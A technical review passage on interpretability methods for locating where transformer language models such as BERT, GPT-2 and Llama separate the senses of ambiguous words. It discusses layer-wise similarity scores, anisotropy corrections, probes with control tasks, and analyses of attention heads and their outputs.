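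GPT-style models can behave differently. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared 21 models from the BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used homonyms with two meanings and had a language model write ten sentences for each meaning, which three linguists then checked. They converted cosines into angles, since equal differences in cosine can correspond to very different angles. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is a change of about 10 degrees, for instance, but a fall from 0.50 to 0.46 is a change of less than 3. Their measure of similarity, in degrees, is

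A(x, y) = 90 − arccos(cos(x, y))

and their disambiguation score is

D = (A_same − B_same) − (A_diff − B_diff)

where A_same and A_diff are the average similarities for occurrences with the same meaning and with different meanings. B_same and B_diff are the similarities of randomly chosen words from the same sentences. A score of 10 means that, after this adjustment, same-sense vectors are 10 degrees closer than different-sense vectors. The table gives the layer with the highest score and the number of layers, counting from 1.

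| Model | English: best layer | D | Chinese: best layer | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (uncased) | 7 of 12 | 18.5 | – | – |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 12 of 24 | 25.3 | 15 of 24 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 of 12 | 9.6 | 6 of 12 | 1.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 15.8 | 29 of 48 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 32 | 16.9 | 24 of 32 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 14.0 | 10 of 28 | 6.9 |

In English, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored highest in an early layer, while GPT-2 XL scored highest in its last. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) also found that the lower layers of Llama 2 encode word meaning better than the higher ones. So some families of GPT-style models separate senses early, but not all do. This may also vary by language, since Llama-3.1-8B's best layer moved from 6 in English to 24 in Chinese. But the Chinese scores were much lower, so a small change in the curve could move the peak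 a long way.

Differences in part of speech may also contribute to the early English peaks. Half of the homonyms change their part of speech with their meaning, like "fly" the insect and "fly" the action. Ma and colleagues found that these were easier to separate than homonyms that keep the same part of speech. In English, this advantage was almost always greatest at an earlier layer than the overall peak. Some of the early separation may therefore come from heads that help distinguish nouns from verbs. Reporting the two kinds of homonym separately shows how much separation remains when both meanings have the same part of speech.

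BERT-style models scored higher than much larger GPT-style models, with DeBERTa-v3-large ahead of Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison favours BERT-style models if the cue often comes after the homonym, because a GPT-style model's vector for a word can't reflect later words. Marques and colleagues warn that a lower score for a GPT-style model doesn't show weaker sensitivity to context unless the experiment controls the homonym's position.

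### Where separation begins and where it peaks

The best layer differs between these studies, even for the same model. For BERT-base (uncased), Ma and colleagues put it at layer 7, while Teglia and colleagues put it at layer 10 on SemCor and 11 on the dictionary. Coenen and colleagues saw accuracy rise all the way to layer 12.

This is partly because the studies used different words and measured different things. Ma and colleagues measured the gap between two unrelated meanings. The centroid studies counted how often the right sense was nearest, mostly among finer senses. That count can stay the same while the gap shrinks. In DeBERTa, for example, the gap on SemCor fell by about a quarter between layers 7 and 10, from 12.8 to 9.4, but the F1 score fell by only 1.5 points.

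For a claim about early heads, the layer where separation begins matters more than the layer where it peaks. If the vectors for "bat" first separate by sense at layer 3, heads in layer 4 and above cannot have caused that first separation. The peak is where the senses are furthest apart, after many layers have added to the vector. Early heads may have produced most of the separation even if the peak comes late, as BERT's large gains by layer 4 suggest. The sense may also remain available after the peak. Scott and colleagues found that the distance between senses shrinks in late layers even while the model's predictions continue to diverge.

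Most evidence suggests that separation begins in the early layers, though gradually. In BERT-base, "class" is already grouped by meaning at layer 1, and DeBERTa has a small gap there. Yavas (2024), in *Assessing the Significance of Encoded Information in Contextualized Representations*, clustered vectors from a cased version of BERT-base and compared the clusters with the true senses. The match improved most steeply between layers 3 and 5 of 12 for homonyms but had no such steep rise for polysemous words, so an average over both kinds of word would hide the difference.

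Finding the layer where senses start to separate requires a rule for how large the gap must be. One option is to shuffle the sense labels within each word many times and recompute the gap each time. By this rule, separation begins at the first layer where the real gap exceeds nearly all the shuffled gaps and also exceeds the gap for an unambiguous control word such as "armchair".

### Vectors crowded into a narrow cone

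A high cosine does not always mean that two words are similar. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older non-transformer model. In almost all layers, the average cosine was above zero because the vectors pointed in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Anisotropy generally increased with depth, and in GPT-2's last layer the average cosine between two random words was close to 1. Two uses of "bank" with a cosine of 0.95 might therefore be very similar in one layer and no more alike than two random words in another.

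The usual correction is to subtract the average cosine of random word pairs at the same layer, as Garí Soler and Apidianaki did with 2,183 English pairs. This helps when comparing raw similarities across layers. It doesn't change the difference between same-sense and different-sense similarity if both have the same baseline, because the baseline cancels out. Ma and colleagues used a separate baseline for each, which also adjusts for the greater similarity between sentences about the same meaning.

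Subtracting a baseline also doesn't undo the crowding. Suppose "bank" has the vector (1, 0, 10) in a money sentence and (0, 1, 10) in a river sentence, where the third component is the same for every word in the layer. The cosine is 0.99, even though the first two components completely separate the senses. A better correction here is to subtract the average vector of many different tokens at that layer from each vector. If the first two components average zero across those tokens, this leaves (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the cosine falls to 0.

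A large component can also vary between sentences. If the third component depends on the word's position, a second money sentence might give (1, 0, 2). The first money vector has a cosine of 0.93 with this vector but 0.99 with the river vector, so the nearest-neighbour method would choose the wrong sense. The work on positional artefacts described earlier found dominant components of this kind in real models.

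Subtracting the average is not enough in this case, because the component still varies far more than the others. Researchers can standardise each component by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured over a large sample of tokens. They can also remove the few largest components. Standardising gives more weight to components that may contain only noise, and removing the largest components may discard useful information. It is safest to choose the correction using words outside the test set and report the results with and without it. If standardising moves the starting layer from 2 to 6, that layer is weak evidence about early heads.

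### Clusters that follow something other than sense

Even with these corrections, two vectors may be close for reasons unrelated to the target word's sense. Yavas tested how well BERT-base's vectors group by sense, using SemCor sentences that covered 19 groups of unrelated senses and 39 groups of related ones. An algorithm sorted each word's vectors into as many clusters as the word had senses. Yavas then compared the clusters with the true senses using the adjusted Rand index, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last layer scored highest, averaging 0.68 for unrelated senses and 0.36 for related ones.

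To find out what the clusters did follow, Yavas took ten words with two senses each and described each sentence by simple features: the words it contained, the target's grammatical form, role and position, and the parts of speech next to the target. A classifier then used these features to predict each sentence's cluster. The features predicted the clusters better than they predicted the true senses (F1 of 0.82 against 0.76). Using only the ten most useful features for each word gave 0.85, compared with 0.39 for ten random ones. Many of the most useful features had little to do with sense, such as punctuation, the past tense and the target's position.

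The clusters for "foot" matched its two senses perfectly and depended on sensible features: a preceding number or the word "inch" for the unit of length, and a preceding pronoun or determiner for the body part. For "ask", which can mean to request something or to put a question, the match was only 0.16. Its clusters depended on whether the verb was in its base form, whether it was the sixth token, and whether the sentence contained "and" or "go". A classifier trained on the same features to predict the sense of "ask" reached an F1 of 0.81, so the context did contain better clues.

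Yavas's result shows that clusters in a word's vectors need not match its senses. It does not show what drives similarity in early layers, because Yavas judged by hand which features were relevant to sense and examined them only in the last layer. Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, found a similar mismatch for "arms", again in BERT's last layer. The best clustering put weapons in one group but split the body part into three groups that differed in mood, with one example frightened, one affectionate and one confident. Across the words they tested, the best match between clusters and WordNet senses scored 0.457 on the same index.

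A word's vectors can encode its sense even when they cluster poorly. For a few very common words, Yenicelik and colleagues found that a trained classifier could separate the two main senses with up to 89% accuracy. Cosine similarity uses every direction in the vector at full weight, while the sense may depend on only a few. Coenen and colleagues trained a transformation that brought same-sense vectors together, and it improved disambiguation much more at early layers than at the last layer, where the F1 score rose only from 71.1 to 71.5. Plain distances may therefore make the senses appear to separate at a later layer than they actually do.

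Two-dimensional maps can make clusters look more distinct than they are, or hide separation that exists in the full vectors. Marques and colleagues therefore use maps only as illustrations and calculate their scores from the full vectors.

### From a layer to its heads

Suppose all the checks succeed, and the vectors for "bat" begin to separate by sense at layer 3 of BERT-base. Any of the 36 attention heads in the first three layers might have contributed, either directly or through another word's vector. The feed-forward layer in layer 3 could also have amplified a difference that was too small to measure before. These possibilities can all produce the same vectors at the end of layer 3, so we cannot identify the responsible head from the distances between them.

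## Probing each layer and sub-layer for word sense

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict the target word's sense from its vector at one point inside the model. It learns which directions in the vector to use, whereas cosine distance weights them all equally. Researchers can also take the vector between a layer's attention heads and its feed-forward sub-layer to separate what the two contribute.

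### Training and scoring a probe

The researchers first run labelled sentences through the model and save the target's vector h at the chosen layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. For a word with two senses, a linear probe then calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where p is the probability of the first sense, w holds one weight for each component of h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the correct senses get high probabilities. The score is the probe's accuracy, or F1, on sentences kept out of training. Each layer gets its own probe.

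In an earlier example, "bank" had the vectors (1, 0, 10) and (1, 0, 2) in two money sentences and (0, 1, 10) in a river sentence. The large third component caused the nearest-neighbour method to give the wrong sense. A probe with w = (4, −4, 0) and b = 0 gives that component zero weight. It assigns the money sense a 98% probability for both money vectors and a 2% probability for the river vector.

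As before, the baseline is to always choose the most common sense. Some researchers use non-linear probes, which pass the vector through a hidden layer and can find patterns that a weighted sum misses. This extra power makes a high score harder to interpret.

### When the probe has learned the task itself

Suppose a head copies a trace of "furry" into the vector for "bat". A probe trained on enough sentences can learn that "furry" goes with the animal label and score well, even if the model has not yet done anything to treat "bat" as an animal.

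Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this problem. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, the older non-transformer model. For the control task, they gave each word form a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined

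selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large non-linear probe can memorise almost any labelling. Shrinking the hidden layer helped limit this, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

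Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer was slightly more accurate because word identity is easier to read there. The same problem affects early layers in transformers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes on the first layers were 80 to 100% accurate, but their selectivity was close to zero. Probes for inflection, such as past tense or plural, had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1.

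Hewitt and Liang's control doesn't work for a single ambiguous word, because every "bat" would get the same label. One alternative is to attach the random labels to the cues, so that "furry" and "metal" share one label and "winged" and "wooden" share the other. With a larger set of cues, a probe that learns such labels as easily as the real senses may only be recognising the cue words. A stricter test is to train the probe on some cues, such as "furry" and "wooden", and score it on others, such as "winged" and "metal".

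Even that test can mislead, because "wooden" and "metal" are both materials. The investigator should therefore also train the same kind of probe on the control word "armchair" and compare the scores.

The control should also account for any other cue that the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a model's internal state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could have done well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes outperformed their shuffled counterparts. For word sense, researchers can shuffle the labels among sentences in which the target word has the same position.

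*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a weakness in control tasks, which assume that a model's vectors contain nothing that would help with random labels. But the labels depend on the word, and the vectors usually identify the word. The paper's method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74% on a control task even though other tests suggested that it had learned very little. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it does not prove that the vectors lack the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats low selectivity in much the same way.

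### Where sense becomes readable in BERT

In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020), Zhao, Dufter and colleagues trained probes to predict which of 34 broad classes a word belongs to in a sentence. For example, "Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". The sentences came from Wikipedia, and about 62% of the test items were people, places or organisations, so the task is much coarser than choosing a WordNet sense. Each class had its own non-linear probe with 1,024 hidden units. The training and test sets contained different words, so memorising the target words would not have helped.

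The table gives F1 scores for BERT-base. The paper numbers the layers from 0 to 11, but here they run from 1 to 12.

| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.645 | 0.688 | 0.708 | 0.737 | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.828 | 0.831 |

The largest gain from one layer to the next came at layer 2, and half of the total gain had occurred by layer 4. The last two layers together added only 0.003. Zhao and colleagues concluded that BERT does most of its contextual interpretation in the lower layers.

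Their baselines weaken the evidence from the first few layers. In one, they gave every word a random vector and represented the target word by the average of the vectors in its sentence. Random vectors contain no information about meaning, but the probes still reached 0.630, because they could learn from about 2.2 million training sentences which words tend to accompany each class. Layer 1 of BERT scored only 0.015 higher. Averaging ordinary word embeddings from fastText, an older system, gave 0.707, which BERT did not clearly beat until layer 4. An average of the context would therefore explain the scores of the first few layers about as well as a head that picks out the right cue.

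Some of the improvement in later layers may also have little to do with the individual sentence. Zhao and colleagues averaged each word's BERT vectors over many sentences and tested whether the average showed all the classes the word can have. Such an average cannot show which class applies in a particular sentence, but the score still rose from 0.744 at layer 1 to 0.809 at layer 10. Deeper layers therefore also seem to contain better general information about words.

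One experiment tested how much context BERT needs by removing all words more than 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 words from the target on each side. Most of the improvement came from the nearest two to four words, and the estimated useful window was about five words on each side. In "The Azande speak Zande, which they call Pa-Zande", the probe recognised "Zande" as a language and not a people only when "speak" was included. This is evidence for local cues, but a domain cue can also be within five words of the target. The experiment also cannot show how far individual heads attend when the whole sentence is available.

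*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* describes a search for meaningful directions that used no sense labels. It writes each vector x from a 12-layer BERT as

x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ

where the directions φ are the same for every layer and most of the amounts α are zero. One direction responded strongly to "left". At layer 0, its strongest responses mixed the leaving sense with uses such as "the left hand" and "left wing". By layer 2 most of them had the leaving sense, and by layer 4 all of them did.

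The paper then checked this direction on the Brown corpus, a collection of English text with part-of-speech labels. At layer 0, the direction responded about equally to "left" as a verb and to its other uses. At layer 4, the strength of its response identified the verb with an F1 of 96.5, about the same as a BERT model trained for part-of-speech tagging (96.3). This classifier takes only a single number as input, so it can memorise little, which makes its score stronger evidence than a high score from a large probe.

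However, the Brown corpus test measures only part of speech, and the senses of "left" differ in other ways too. "Left" is a verb form in both "left the room" and "was left with nothing", so the test doesn't separate those senses. "Left" may also be an unusually clear example. It is unclear whether the paper's layer 0 is the embedding or the output of the first layer. If it is the embedding, the senses could not have differed there, and the result doesn't show how much the first layer's heads contribute.

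### Before and after the attention step

To separate the effects of attention and the feed-forward layer, researchers can train probes at three points in the same layer. Leaving out BERT's rescaling steps, the vectors are

h_before

h_middle = h_before + a

h_after = h_middle + f

where a is the sum of what the attention heads write and f is what the feed-forward layer writes. Suppose the probes are 60% accurate before attention, 72% after attention and 80% after the feed-forward layer. Attention has then added 12 percentage points and the feed-forward layer another 8.

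These numbers only approximate each sub-layer's contribution. The feed-forward layer cannot read other words, so its 8 points may reflect information that the heads brought in but the linear probe couldn't yet use. Pythia needs a slightly different method because its attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel on the same input. Pythia never computes the middle vector, but researchers can construct it by adding a to h_before.

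Another option is to probe a alone, or the output of a single head. This shows what the heads write without the information that the target already had. The two methods can give very different results. Li and Subramani's probes identified a word's base form from the middle layers' attention outputs only 20 to 40% of the time, compared with 60 to 90% from the residual stream. A sense that appears in a may not be new, because "bat" can attend to itself and a head may just repeat a distinction that an earlier layer made.

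In *Where exactly does contextualization in a PLM happen?*, Vijayakumar, Ostermann and colleagues (2023) compared the parts of each BERT-base layer without training a probe. For each ambiguous word, they took two sentences that used it in different senses and measured the cosine similarity between the word's two vectors. The average was 0.63 for attention outputs, 0.73 inside the feed-forward layer and 0.86 for the output of the whole layer. They concluded that attention shows stronger and earlier signs of context than the other parts.

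Part of this difference arises because the layer's output, unlike the attention output, still includes the word's own embedding, which is nearly the same in both sentences. As with the crowded vectors described earlier, this shared part raises the cosine without changing the difference between the two sentences' vectors. The experiment also had no pairs in which the word kept the same sense, so its results cannot distinguish the effect of a change of sense from that of a change of wording.

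There were 58 sentences, two for each of 29 words, and the target word always came second, after "The", as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief". The fixed position removes one possible confound but leaves open whether the result holds at other positions. It also puts every cue after the target, so the sentences would not work for a GPT-style model.

A follow-up by Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, added linear probes and longer sentences with the target in varying positions. The results depended heavily on the sentences:

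| Sentences | Target position | Probe results |
|---|---|---|
| 58 short sentences | Always second | Best in the middle and upper layers |
| 228 longer sentences, one per sense | Varies | Very poor throughout |
| 34,879 longer sentences | Varies | Almost the same at every layer and sub-layer |

The cosines changed too. In the short sentences, the target's vectors differed most in the upper layers. In the longer ones, the parts of each layer followed separate patterns, and in the lower layers the vectors inside the feed-forward layer differed more than the attention outputs. Vijayakumar and colleagues warn against generalising from one position or length to another. Position, length and type of text changed together, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

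The probe scores also have problems. A fifth of the 58 sentences are held out, so one test sentence changes the score by about 8 percentage points. If the sense labels in the second set were specific to each word, a held-out sense would never have appeared in training, and no probe could have predicted it. The third set has many more examples of some senses than others, so a probe that always chose the most common sense could get the same score at every layer. These experiments are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that early attention heads help settle word sense.

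### Sparse autoencoders and ambiguous words

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's vector as a combination of many learned features, only some of which are active at once. It is closely related to the dictionary method that found the direction for "left". The researchers used 1,112 sentence pairs from WiC, half with the same sense and half with different senses. For each sentence, they found the feature that responded most strongly to the target word. Ideally, the two sentences in a pair would share this feature if and only if they used the word in the same sense.

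They reported that deeper layers and the attention module help distinguish senses. Both conclusions rest largely on specificity, the share of different-sense pairs whose strongest features differ. Specificity began to rise around layer 6 of 12, counting from 1. In layer 4, it was markedly higher for the attention output than for the feed-forward output or the residual stream.

But specificity is high whenever the strongest feature changes often, even if it changes between sentences that use the word in the same sense. Minegishi and colleagues demonstrate this with an autoencoder that picks one of its 24,576 features at random. It almost never picks the same feature twice, so its specificity is close to 100%, but its accuracy is 50%, which is chance. The attention output in layer 4 had high specificity but a lower F1 score than the other two components. This shows that its features vary with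 context, but not that they track the word's sense.

Accuracy, which counts both kinds of pair, gives little support for a late start. It was 66% at layer 4 and 64% at layer 6 with the default autoencoder size, and 66% and 67% with the largest. These layers are too close together to establish a trend, but there is no sign that senses become much easier to distinguish at layer 6.

### Why the results for early layers differ

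A newer and larger model shows a different pattern. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on SemCor at each layer of Gemma 3 12B, a GPT-style model from Google. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and partly recovered in the later ones, which did no better than the early layers. The researchers suggest that a token's vector in the higher layers contains more about the whole text and less about the individual word.

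Another possible explanation is that the probes relied on word identity, so high accuracy in the first layers need not mean that the model has used the context. The probes chose among the 1,000 most frequent senses of many different words. Knowing the word rules out nearly all of them, and the word's usual sense is then often correct. Rizwan and colleagues also found that a token's identity was easiest to read in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. Always choosing each word's most frequent sense would be a useful baseline.

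| Study | Model | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | BERT-base | Broad classes | Non-linear probes | Fastest gains in lower layers, peak at layer 12 |
| *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* | BERT, 12 layers | "Left" as a verb or not | One learned direction | Nearly separate by layer 4, counting from 0 |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues (2024) | BERT-base | Related senses, short sentences | Linear probes | Best in middle and upper layers |
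| Minegishi and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Same or different sense | Strongest feature | Specificity rises from about layer 6 |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 1,000 frequent senses | Linear probes | Later layers no better than early ones |

Some of these results are compatible, since Zhao and colleagues found both a fast early rise and a late peak in the same model. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Telling a language from a people, or a verb from an adjective, may take fewer layers than telling a newspaper company from a copy of its paper. The GPT-2 study counts changes in only the strongest feature, so it could miss a sense that several features express together.

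The most consistent evidence is that broad distinctions of meaning and part of speech become much easier to read from BERT's representations within the first third of its layers. These studies do not establish where closely related senses begin to separate, or where separation begins in GPT-style models. None of them trained probes on carefully matched sentences both before and after attention, which a claim about early heads would require.

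### Readable information that the model may not use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it. Suppose the vector for "bank" is (1, 1) in money sentences and (−1, −1) in river sentences, and later layers use only the first component. If an early head writes only the second component, a probe on that head's output will identify the sense perfectly, but removing the head won't change the model's predictions. Researchers therefore also need to intervene on heads.

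Scott and colleagues found that vectors in late layers still influence the model's predictions after the two senses have moved closer together. A low probe score at a layer therefore doesn't show that its heads are unimportant, since the model may be using a small difference or one that a linear probe cannot detect.

Li and Subramani changed the vectors as well as probing them. To turn a past-tense verb such as "jumped" into an "-ing" form, they added the average difference between the vectors for the two forms. This worked less well in middle layers that concentrate most of their variation in a few directions, although probes on those layers remained accurate. They judged success by whether their own probe's prediction changed. A stronger test would check whether the model's continuation of the text changed.

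## Reading which words an early head attends to

Distances and probes can narrow the search to a layer, but each layer of BERT-base has 12 attention heads. To choose among them, investigators usually start with the attention weights, which the model already computes, so reading them requires no extra training. A head that carries information directly from "furry" to "bat" must give "furry" some weight. But heads unrelated to word sense may also give it weight, so the weight means little without a comparison.

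### Scoring every head

The basic procedure is to run each test sentence through the model, record the weight from the target word to the cue in every head, and average over the sentences:

score = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

where w₁ is the head's weight from target to cue in the first sentence, and so on. BERT-base yields 144 scores, one per head. The direction matters. The weight from "bat" to "furry" controls what "bat" takes in, while the weight from "furry" to "bat" controls what "furry" takes in. BERT computes both, and only the weight from "bat" to "furry" can change the vector for "bat" in that layer.

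Researchers also need a rule for cues that the model splits into several tokens. Rivière and Trott averaged the weights on the pieces, while Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues added them in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). If "marinated" becomes three tokens with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.6 but the average is 0.2. Averaging therefore makes a split cue look weaker than a single-token cue, while adding keeps the total over all words at 1.

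The simplest baseline is an even spread of attention. In "In the photo she saw the furry bat", a GPT-style model with one token per word has eight tokens for "bat" to attend to, so an even spread gives each of them 0.125. Almost any head that attends to the previous token will beat that. It is more informative to compare each head with itself, using the sentence in which "large" replaces the cue and the sentences in which "armchair" replaces "bat". The numbers here are invented:

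| Head | "bat" to cue | "bat" to "large" | "armchair" to cue | "armchair" to "large" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The contrast is how much more attention "bat" gives to a cue than to "large", minus the same difference for "armchair". Head A has the highest raw score, but it attends to whatever precedes the noun. Head B responds to informative adjectives before any noun. Only head C behaves differently when the noun is ambiguous.

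Heads A and B could still help settle the sense, since both move information from "furry" to "bat", where later components could use it. The contrast tests whether a head specialises in ambiguous words, which is a stronger claim than saying it helps disambiguate them.

Rivière and Trott subtract each head's average attention to the previous token from its attention to the cue. This needs no extra sentences, but the average covers words of every kind. A head that attends to the previous token only from nouns would have a low average and a high weight on the cue, so it would pass this test. The comparison with "large" would identify such a head.

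An average can also hide differences between the senses. A score of 0.5 could mean 0.5 in every sentence, or 0.9 for animal bats and 0.1 for baseball bats. With 144 heads, a few will score well by luck. One remedy is to choose heads using half the words and report their scores on the other half.

### Neighbours, separators and broad attention in BERT

Clark and colleagues studied BERT-base's attention heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each. Nine heads gave more than half of their attention, on average, to a neighbouring token. Four attended to the previous token, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8 of 12 (counting from 1), and five attended to the next token, with two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6. Six of the nine are therefore in the first third of the network, the part relevant to early disambiguation. Each of them would score highly if the cue were always the neighbour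 of the target that the head attends to.

Many other heads give most of their attention to tokens that carry no meaning. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to the markers that separate passages, though an even spread would give each marker less than 1%. Early heads more often attended to the marker that opens the input. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to a separator to do nothing when its usual function doesn't apply. In one layer 8 head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Gradient estimates also indicate that, from layer 5 on, changing the attention to separators has little effect on BERT's predictions.

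Dropping the markers and rescaling the remaining weights can make an idle head look active. If "bat" puts 0.95 of its attention on the separator, 0.04 on "furry" and 0.01 on everything else, rescaling raises the weight on "furry" to 0.8.

Some heads, especially in the lowest layers, spread their attention widely, typically giving no word more than 10% of it. Their output is roughly an average of the whole passage. Such a head could add the general subject matter of "cave", "wings" and "night" to the representation of "bat" while giving each of those words a tiny weight. Ranking heads by their weight on one cue would miss it, so a search for heads that use domain cues should add up the weights on all the relevant words.

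Clark and colleagues also tested whether heads follow grammatical relations. For each word, they found the other word that a head gave the most weight and checked whether the two words had a given relation. Their baseline always chose the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

| Attention from | to | Layer of best head | Accuracy | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | its verb | 8 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
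| Determiner | its noun | 8 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Adjective | its noun | 4 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Modifying noun | its noun | 4 | 70.4% | 70.2% |

"Furry bat" and "fruit bat" are examples of the last two relations. The best head for both is an early one, but for modifying nouns it barely beats the fixed-distance baseline. It also attends in the wrong direction to help settle the sense of "bat", because "furry" attends to "bat" and so receives information about the noun. The direct-object head attends in a useful direction, since it would give "case" information from "polished" in "polished the case", but it is in layer 8, well past the early layers.

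No single head captured grammatical relations well overall. The best head attended most to the right word 34.5% of the time, while a trained combination of all the heads' attention weights reached 61%. Information from a cue may likewise reach the ambiguous word through several heads, with none standing out.

### Searching for tokens with similar head outputs

Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to but not what information it takes from them. *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) is a tool that compares the outputs of heads directly. It first runs a large text, labelled with parts of speech and grammatical roles, through the model and stores every head's output for every token. The user then picks a token in a new sentence and one or more heads. The tool joins the outputs of those heads into a single vector, finds the 50 stored tokens with the highest cosine similarity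 to it, and displays them in their original sentences, with counts of their labels.

Before joining the outputs, exBERT normalises each one to the same length so that all the heads count equally. The cosine between two joined vectors is then the average of the cosines for the separate heads. The drawback is that a head that barely changes the token counts as much as one that changes it a great deal.

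The published example masks "escape" in the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city", so BERT must infer from context what kind of word is missing. The searches looked for matches in a stored text, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. At layer 5 of 12 (counting from 0), a search with the masked token's own vector found only some signs of a verb, while a search with the outputs of that layer's heads found mostly verbs. The token's own vector didn't clearly match verbs until layer 6. A search of head outputs can therefore detect information before the token's vector shows it clearly, but this example concerns part of speech in a single sentence and is not evidence about word senses.

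Hoover and colleagues also searched with the output of a layer 2 head that always attends to the next word. They used its output for "of", which is followed by "her" in the test sentence. The matches had the same part of speech as "of" and tended to come before possessive words such as "his". So a head that attends purely by position can still pass on information about the word it attends to. In the same way, a previous-token head could pass information about "furry" to "bat" without responding to either word's meaning.

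Applying the method to word senses would require a text with sense labels. An investigator would take a head's output at "bat" in "furry bat", search the text for similar outputs, and count how many matches are animal bats. The count would leave out matches that also follow "furry", because they would be similar even if the head had only copied the adjective. Repeating the search with "armchair" in place of "bat" would show how much of the similarity comes from "furry" alone.

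### Building sense vectors from attention weights

Two studies from 2025 used attention weights to sort the occurrences of a word by sense. Ion, Păiș and colleagues (2025) studied 34 Romanian words in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Using Transformer’s Attention Mechanism*. For each sentence, they collected the three words most strongly linked to the target word in each head of every layer of a BERT model. They then represented the sentence as a list of context words with their attention weights, and clustered similar lists.

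They compared the clusters with hand-labelled senses using the V-Measure, which is 100% when the clusters match the senses exactly. For the adjective "aerian" ("aerial"), the attention lists scored 18.8%, compared with at most 7.4% for BERT's ordinary last-layer vectors. These figures average the scores for the Romanian sentences and their English translations.

The comparison favours the attention lists. Ion and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on the 1,000 labelled sentences for "aerian", then reported results on those same sentences. Most of the settings applied only to the attention lists, so the lists had many more chances of a high score. The labelled sentences were also unbalanced, with about 87% using the same sense of the word.

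They then used the clusters to assign dictionary senses to all 34 words. Average accuracy was 63.9%, against 62.1% for the same labelling method without clusters. The entire improvement came from "Aerian", whose accuracy rose from 0.3% to 83.9%. For the other 33 words, average accuracy was lower with clusters (63.3%) than without them (64.0%). For many of the words, the clustering put about 99% of sentences in one group.

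Kaše, Lang and Pavlas (2025), in *Embedded in the Labyrinth*, studied the Latin word "labyrinthus", which can refer to the maze of Greek myth, a physical structure, a state of confusion, a scientific complexity or part of the inner ear. They used a language model to label the sense of each occurrence, then tested how well classifiers could predict those labels from different descriptions of the occurrence. The best classifier combined the word's vector, a list of attention weights and counts of the surrounding words, and reached an average F1 of 0.678.

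The word counts alone did better than most of the classifiers that used only attention or only the word's vector. Attention weights pick out words related to the sense, but so does a plain list of nearby words. Kaše and colleagues also describe their weights as running from the rest of the text to the target, and weights in that direction do not contribute to the target's own vector.

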